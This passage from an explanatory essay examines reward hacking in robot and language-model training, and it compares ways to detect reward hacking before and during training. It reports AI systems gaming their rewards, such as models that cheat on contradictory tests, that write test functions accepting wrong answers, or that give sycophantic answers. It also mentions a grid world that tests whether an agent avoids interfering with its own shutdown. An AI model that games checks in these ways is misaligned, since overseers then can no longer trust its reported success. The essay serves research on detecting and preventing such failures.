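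An agent's behavior can even change within a single rollout. In one run on the track, GPT-5-mini settled into stepping back and forth between two tiles only after step 36 of 50, so a 30-step test would not have shown it.

Regular testing during training partly solves this problem. In the ten-choice example, a tester who ran 1,000 rollouts at every stage and could recognise a hover would probably find it while it still occurred in fewer than 1% of them. On a physical arm, 1,000 ten-second rollouts take almost three hours, plus the time to reset the scene, which is slow but possible. Regular testing doesn't help with a true jump, such as the one between two network sizes, because there is no intermediate policy to test.

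### Deciding whether a test went well

If the engineer scores the tests with the same ratings used to train the claw, every hover counts as a grasp. A policy that hovers in 60% of rollouts may then look more reliable than one that attempts real grasps and misses a few balls, and running more tests would only make the engineer more confident in that wrong conclusion.

Programming benchmarks have this problem too. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit by the software company Cursor, which had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of coding tasks. According to this review, in 63% of the attempts that the benchmark counted as successes, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

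The robot studies measure success separately from the reward. Karnik and colleagues use a program that checks whether the drawer is actually closed, and Uesato and colleagues use one that checks the height of the humanoid's head. Such checks are easy to write for simple tasks in a simulator, which records exactly where everything is. It is much harder to write a check for whether a kitchen is clean, which is often why designers use a learned reward model.

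These measures also miss some failures. In the benchmark where Watts and Cui tested π0.5, a task counts as complete if the goal is met at any single time step, so a robot could put a pot on the stove, knock it off again and still pass. Karnik and colleagues show a robot knocking objects off the table after it was told to rotate a block slightly while keeping it in place. A plain success rate would not include that damage.

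The scene search by Zhao and colleagues can also miss consistent reward hacking. It runs the policy four times in each scene and gives the scene a failure score of zero if all four runs fail, because later training needs some successful runs. If a policy hacked its reward in every run of a scene, an independent measure of success would count all four runs as failures, and the scene would score zero. If the success check itself were faulty, later training would teach the policy to repeat the behavior that the check wrongly counted as success.

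An agent can score well for the wrong reason even on a sound measure. One of the grid worlds tests whether an agent avoids interfering with its own shutdown, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41. When Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning, they found it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked straight onto it.

### Language models that already hack

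Some of the best evidence against the argument comes from language models that hack the reward without any training on the task. In the grid world with the supervisor, GPT-5-mini had a visible reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13. In a tomato-watering world, its visible reward was 13 and its hidden score was 3. A tester who had the hidden score could have seen both gaps immediately.

There is reason to be careful with this result, because Çağatan and Zhao's prompts gave the models the grid and a list of actions but not the goal. All four models they tested took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, which suggests that they didn't know the rule rather than that they were exploiting the supervisor's absence. In one comparison, on the track, stating the goal raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score from −9 to 22, although the related Thinking model scored 48 without being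 told the goal.

The other reason is that these models had already been trained beyond imitation. Çağatan and Zhao note that developers typically train such models with reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. If that training had already taught the models to pursue whatever earns points, the optimisation happened before the test, though with different rewards.

Rogero also reproduces a comparison that METR published in June 2025. METR gave a model the same task with different additions to the prompt and recorded how often the model hacked the reward.

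| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 attempts per prompt. If there were 20, then 70% and 80% mean 14 and 16 attempts, and the difference could easily be chance. The table therefore gives little reason to think any of these sentences helped.

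Hacking this persistent is easy for a tester to find, though. If the model hacks in 70% of attempts, there is less than a 3% chance that three attempts will all be free of hacking. A tester who read the model's code as well as its score would notice the problem almost at once under any of the five prompts.

Prompts make a much larger difference in some other tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On the easier set, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases with a loose prompt and in 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. On the harder set, built from real software projects, a similar change in the prompt reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%.

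A tester who had tried only the strict prompt on the easier tasks would have concluded that GPT-5 rarely cheated. Varying the inputs reveals the hacking in this case because the model hacks only under some conditions. Those conditions also suggest remedies. Letting GPT-5 hand a task back to a person cut its cheating on the harder set from 54% to 9%, though the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

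Impossible tasks should also help find reward failures in robots. If an engineer put the ball behind glass, the claw could not grasp it, so if the reward model scored any rollout as a grasp, that score would be wrong.

It is less clear how common such hacking is outside tests like these. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated reward hacking "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The rating rests on two studies, which found hacking at low rates. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for generalising to real use. Many of the cases Rogero lists are more recent, but they too come from software tasks, and none involves a robot.

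### When the claim holds

Before training on the reward, varying prompts and test scenes is likely to miss a reward failure. With the ten-choice exploit, 1,000 tests of the imitating claw have a 0.01% chance of including a full hover, even if the tester would recognise one. Changing the ball or the lighting is unlikely to help much, because the policy would still have a low probability of making all ten choices. Tests that find no hover at this stage are therefore good evidence about the imitating claw, but they provide almost none about how the claw will behave after training on the reward.

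Varying prompts and test scenes can reveal a reward failure once a policy already hacks and the tester has an independent measure of success. The fully trained claw would hover in about 600 of the same 1,000 tests, so a handful of tests would be enough to reveal the problem. Varying the tests also helps find the scenes or prompts in which the policy hacks most. But if the tester relies on the proxy, all 600 hovers count as successes, and the reward failure stays hidden even after training.

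Policies that carry over a tendency to hack from earlier training fall between these two cases. Most of the robot policies in the tests above learned by imitation, which gives them little opportunity to develop this tendency. It may become more common as developers train one general policy with reinforcement learning on many tasks and then reuse it for new ones. Testing such a policy on a new task could reveal exploits before any training on that task, as it did with the language models, but only exploits that earlier training had already made likely.

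## Finding failures by working out what optimisation will favour

Testing a policy before it has trained on a reward reveals little about that reward. A developer can learn more by comparing how different behaviours score under the reward and working out which ones training will make more common. For some rewards, this takes only the reward formula and a calculator. The most demanding method is to train an extra policy solely to exploit the reward.

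### Checking the formula

Algebra was enough to explain both the humanoid's twisted waist and its slow drift under a flat-topped speed reward, and an engineer could have done that algebra before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of analysis into eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars.

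| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of a result |
| Preference order | A drive that everyone considers worse has the higher return |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than staying parked at a crash rate nobody would accept |
| Learnable loophole | Trained policies keep doing something bad that raises the return |
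| Missing attribute | The formula leaves out a result people care about, such as passenger comfort |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same damage, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until one learning algorithm behaved well |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount or what ends a drive |

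A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, but failing any of the last four is only a reason to look more closely.

The second check needs little arithmetic. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. One of the rewards they used came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points when the car ends up fully in the wrong lane and 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. On a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h, the returns are as follows.

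| Drive | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 | about 501 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Arrive safely | 1,000 + 3 | 1,003 |

The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress, so training on this reward favours setting off and crashing over staying parked. Nine of the rewards came with enough detail for the calculation, and seven of them ranked the crash higher. (One of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash does no harm.)

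The third check shows how much risk the other two rewards allow. In one of them, a car has to cross a junction. It loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a crash, and it gains 1 point for getting across. A safe crossing takes four seconds and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit returns −1. If p is the probability of a safe crossing, driving and waiting earn the same when

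0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. Driving therefore earns more than waiting if the car makes just over five safe crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one crash every 110 metres.

The other reward breaks even at about one kilometre per crash. (The paper's appendix lists a return of −516 for this crash, but the reward formula gives about −2,340, which matches the published break-even point.) Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 goes about 2,000 times as far between crashes. All nine rewards break even at a shorter distance per crash than that driver's.

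For CARLA's reward to break even at 2,000 kilometres per crash, the crash penalty would have to be about 2 million points. A penalty that large can stall learning because, early in training, the car crashes so often that staying parked earns more reward than driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the car improves.

Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the trained cars' behaviour and suspect that trial and error explains this. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. This removes the exploits that one particular algorithm finds in one particular length of training. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial ones, which would optimise the reward harder than any trial had.

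Comparing returns can also reveal less dramatic faults. Suppose a robot taxi's reward for each trip is the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second, so the reward leaves out part of why people take taxis.

These checks are weak because someone has to think of the drives to compare. Crashing and staying parked are obvious candidates, but few people would have thought of blocking an on-ramp to raise the average speed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to verify by hand whether a driving reward encourages unwanted behaviour. It proposes programs that generate critical traffic scenarios as a first step towards automatic checks. A tester would still need several behaviours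 to compare in each scenario.

A learned reward model is even harder to read because it has no separate terms for speed or collisions. But a tester can give it videos of two behaviours and see which scores higher.

### Scoring the failures a policy already makes

Developers can get those videos from the policy they plan to train. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations to open the middle drawer of a cabinet with a simulated arm. The researchers trained it further with a reward model called Robometer, which estimates the probability of success from the instruction and eight frames of a rollout. The upper drawer was already partly open. A rollout counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 2 centimetres further and failed to open the middle one. The researchers took these outcomes from the simulator's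 record of each drawer's position, which Robometer never saw.

Before this training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Over five training runs, success rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. In five control runs, where the reward was how far the middle drawer opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

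Developers commonly check that task success rises during training and that the reward model scores successes above failures. Robometer passed both checks. On the initial policy's rollouts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in 352 of the 424 failures the arm had not opened the wrong drawer either, and most of these rollouts made little progress. Successes outscored this group 91% of the time. They outscored the 72 wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

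0.83 × 0.914 + 0.17 × 0.539 = 0.85

Easy comparisons make up most of the average, so it hides the ones the reward model gets wrong. Robometer could recognise that a drawer was opening but not which drawer the instruction referred to. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the top drawer, videos in which the arm had opened the middle one still scored higher.

The same problem appeared with RoboReward 8B, which had done best in its makers' own benchmark. Success rose by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. The researchers also ran the Robometer-trained policies on a real Franka arm without further training. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the initial policy and 10.0% for the control policies. The 14-point gap between the Robometer-trained and control policies has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain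 but its direction is fairly clear.

#### Which outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best policy under this objective gives each rollout a probability of

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β means more optimisation pressure. Under light pressure, the relative growth of an outcome's share is approximately

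(average score of the outcome − average score of all rollouts) / β

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of the rollouts it competes with, even if successes score higher. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, which was below the 0.64 average for successes but above the 0.32 average for all rollouts.

To see the effect of stronger optimisation, suppose a robot succeeds in 30% of rollouts, handles the wrong object in 10% and makes no progress in 60%. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, so the average score is 0.4. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the three shares by exp(1.8), exp(1.4) and exp(0.2), or about 6.05, 4.06 and 1.22, then rescales them to add up to 100%.

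| β | Success | Wrong object | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both become more common as they replace rollouts that make no progress. Once few of those rollouts remain, the share of wrong-object failures falls as higher-scoring successes replace them. That share peaks at about 14%, when the average score reaches 0.7. A developer who knows only the scores can tell that the failure will grow at first, but to predict whether training will end with more or less of it, they also need to know how much optimisation pressure training will apply.

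More pressure helps here only because success has the higher score. If the two scores are swapped, success rises from 30% to 48% at a β of 0.5, then falls to 29% at 0.1, where wrong-object failures make up 71%. Luo and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in a drawer experiment where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the arm. In two runs with the GRPO algorithm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 22 to 107 out of 128 rollouts, and successes fell from 22 to 8.

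#### Testing the prediction

The rule gives developers a simple test they can do before training. They run the initial policy, label each rollout's outcome, score the rollouts with the reward model and compare the average scores for each outcome. In these experiments the test took 120 to 512 rollouts, few enough for a person to label the videos by hand, while one training run took 5,040.

In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack usually replaced a correct one. The researchers therefore compared wrong stacks with correct ones. Comparing them with all rollouts would probably have caused false alarms, because any finished stack scores well above a rollout that stacks nothing.

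The table shows seven of the nine cases that the researchers tested. The re-rendered reward is a repair described below.

| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing rollouts | Share of wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer with its published training method | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
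| Drawer, Robometer, different initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

The other two cases were stacking tasks with the cubes in different places or with an extra decoy colour. The test predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0% in both. The test was right in all nine cases, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. This is better evidence than most explanations of reward hacking have, but the nine cases are not independent, because they cover two tasks and most share an initial policy or a reward model.

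The formula is less reliable for predicting how much a failure will grow. Across 26 settings of the restricted experiments, predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success, where 1 would mean that the two lists had the same order. But the researchers chose β to match the rise in reward that each training run had achieved, so a developer couldn't have made these predictions before training. With unrestricted training on the Robometer reward, the formula predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 points, and the measured rise across eight runs was 10.2. When the reward was a classifier trained to recognise success, the formula predicted that success would rise by 33 points, about twice the actual gain.

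#### Repairing the reward

If the test predicts a problem, training more gently or stopping early only limits the damage. In the Robometer runs, wrong-drawer failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues instead changed the frames that Robometer scores. After each simulated rollout, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position and rendered the frames again, so a wrongly opened drawer appeared untouched.

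With this reward, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about the same as in the control runs. In the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back didn't help, so the reset must have made the difference. The method needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also worked on the real arm, where they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

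This repair assumes that moving an unnamed object never contributes to success, which is false if the robot has to clear a path to a cup. It would also hide collateral damage. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer, the new frames show the vase standing.

The test can only evaluate failures that the policy already produces and that someone has assigned to a separate category. The ten-choice hover from the previous section appears in one rollout in ten million before training, so 512 rollouts almost certainly contain none. A tester who suspects a hover could reveal the fault by staging one, filming it and giving the video to the reward model, but the tester has to think of the exploit first, as with the driving rewards.

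### Simulating the training run

A developer who already knows that an exploit exists may want to know how soon training will make it common. *SimHack* studies this question for language models on coding tasks. In all but 20 of its 325 training runs, a model could earn full marks either by solving a programming problem or by writing its own test function that accepted a wrong answer. In the other 20, the model could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half the sampled answers contain a hack.

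A model's hacking rate before training was a poor guide to the onset. In one comparison, the model that hacked more at the start took longer to reach 50%. The onset also varied widely for the same initial model, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem. Sampling more answers tended to bring the onset forward, probably because it gives training more chances to find a rare exploit and reinforce it. Starting with easy problems also led to an early onset. The paper suggests that this is because the hard problems then come last, and they produce few correct answers for training to reinforce instead of hacks.

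The paper's simulator replaces the neural network with a set of probabilities that the model's answer to each problem will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated training step, it draws a batch of answers and updates the probabilities according to which answers earned more reward than others to the same problem. An answer to one problem can also change the probabilities for other problems, since a model that learns to fake one test may start faking others. The researchers estimated the strength of these effects from a few real training runs. They could then simulate a new training plan 100 times and see how the onset of hacking varied.

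In the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset for a model with 4 billion under eight training plans. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Predictions from five real runs of the same plan were off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much between runs that five give only a rough estimate. One of the eight plans added an error of zero to both averages, perhaps because hacking never reached 50% in any of its runs. Without that plan, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs.

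The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model took about 49. The simulator therefore uses less compute than real runs when a developer has three or more plans to compare, assuming each plan needs only one real run.

The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later with these than with four standard orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. Part of the delay may be due to the designers of the orderings, who were already trying to postpone hacking. A fairer test of the simulator would include hand-designed orderings that the researchers had used it to rule out.

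For a robot, a developer could fit a similar model to physics simulator runs that use little compute, then use it to decide when to inspect a longer run. Nobody seems to have tried this. The approach needs a detector for the hacking and earlier runs in which it occurred, so it can predict when a known exploit will take over but won't help find new ones. It could also fail at a phase transition, because runs from before the change would contain no hacking to fit the model to.

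### Training a policy to find exploits

An optimiser can search for exploits that nobody has predicted. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks against each other. The hacker is a language model that learns to write answers that a fixed reward model scores highly. The auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is actually good. The hacker loses reward for answers that the auditor flags as exploits, which pushes it towards exploits that the auditor misses. The auditor is then trained on those exploits.

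The auditor needs examples of both kinds. Its good examples are answers that people preferred, which the researchers also checked against an independent measure for each task. Finding exploits among the hacker's answers is harder, because some high-scoring answers really are good. The researchers used the formula

suspicion = (1 − C) · G

G is the hacker's score minus the preferred answer's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C compares directions in the reward model's internal activity, and is near 1 if the hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same way as the preferred one does. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected one scores 1 and the hacker's scores 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the suspicion is 0.2, and the hacker's answer is probably just better. If C is 0.25, the suspicion rises to 1.5, because the answer got its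 high score in an unusual way.

In a test with 500 good answers and 500 exploits, the reward model gave both groups almost the same average score, 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer was genuine averaged 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits. The reward model's internal activity therefore contained information about the exploits that its final score did not.

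Beigi and colleagues then trained a new model, multiplying each reward by a power of the auditor's probability. If the probability is squared, a reward keeps 79% of its value at a probability of 0.89 and about 4% at 0.21. The table shows results for the model Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Code that games its tests | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
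| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The third row is useful for a developer who only wants to find and patch faults. Retraining on what the hacker found removed many exploits, but the new policy still gamed the tests in about a third of cases, much as patching a world model can leave other faults to exploit. With the auditor, the rate was lower but still nearly five times the rate before reinforcement learning. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit did little better than chance on some others; one trained on sycophancy, for example, didn't reliably recognise gamed tests.

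The method can miss faults in human preferences themselves, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, because it looks for answers that score well for reasons unlike those behind the preferences. This gap matters for robots. If the preferred clips had included some of the claw hovering, the auditor would have learned to treat hovering as genuine unless someone had checked the ball's position separately.

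In a robot simulator, a developer can use the hacker without the auditor by training a disposable policy on the reward, with more optimisation than the final policy will get, and watching its highest-scoring rollouts. The team that trained a humanoid in a world model did something similar. Its early policies exploited the jumping box, and the team used those runs to correct the model.

#### Stress-testing a high score

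When a policy scores suspiciously high, an evaluator stress test can help explain why. The tester changes something that shouldn't affect the quality of the behaviour, such as the formatting of a written answer or a detail of the physics calculation for a simulated robot, and scores the behaviour again. If the score drops sharply, it probably depended on a flaw in the scoring or the simulator.

In the earlier example, the simulator error behind Sims's twitching swimmers multiplied a fast twitch's energy by 2.7. Halving the time step cuts the error per step to a quarter and doubles the number of steps, so the energy grows only by a factor of 1.0025²⁰⁰, or about 1.6. A slow movement gains about 1% with the original step and 0.5% with the shorter one. If the simulation were rerun with the shorter step, the twitching swimmer would therefore lose much of its speed, while a swimmer that didn't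 rely on the error would hardly change.

Resetting the unnamed objects in the drawer task works similarly. It lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, but lowered that of successes only from 0.64 to 0.61.

Researchers have tried stress tests on simulated reinforcement learning tasks and on language models. The tests catch many exploits but also raise false alarms. For example, a robot that balances on one foot may fall after a tiny change in the physics, even if it earned its original score without an exploit. Each domain also needs its own set of changes, and the tester has to know which changes shouldn't matter to a robot that is really doing the task. Moving the camera would expose the hovering claw, but changing the time step would not.

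### Is this still search?

Training a hacker is also a search, like varying the test scenes, and either can miss an exploit. A clean result therefore applies only to the optimiser that produced it. But training searches over policies and is guided by the reward, so it can reach a ten-step hover that tests of a fixed policy would almost never show.

Each of the methods also needs something that the proxy can't supply.

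| Method | What someone has to supply | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the formula | Behaviours to compare and a judgement of which is worse | Published driving rewards |
| Scoring existing failures | A label for the outcome of each rollout | Simulated arms, with trained policies also run on a real arm |
| Simulating training | Earlier runs with hacking and a detector for it | Language models writing code |
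| Training a hacker and an auditor | Good examples, checked independently of the reward | Language models |
| Stress tests | Changes that shouldn't affect the score | Simulated tasks and language models |

The third and fourth rows have no robot results. The evidence from the real arm is encouraging, but it comes from a single drawer task, and the training was done in simulation.

The stacking experiments also show why varying the scene is still worthwhile. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whether that cube was the correct one or the decoy. When the decoy was in that position, training made wrong stacks more than three times as common. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, training with the same reward model eliminated wrong stacks. A tester who scored rollouts only from the second arrangement would have concluded that the reward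 was safe. Testers therefore have to cover many scenes and work out what training will favour in each.

An audit can also miss a failure if its optimiser is too weak. If developers had audited the traffic simulator's speed reward with a small network, the network would have learned to merge instead of blocking the ramp, and they would have found nothing wrong. An audit should therefore use a hacker at least as capable as the policy that will eventually train on the reward. For the largest robot policies, this could take as much compute as the training run.
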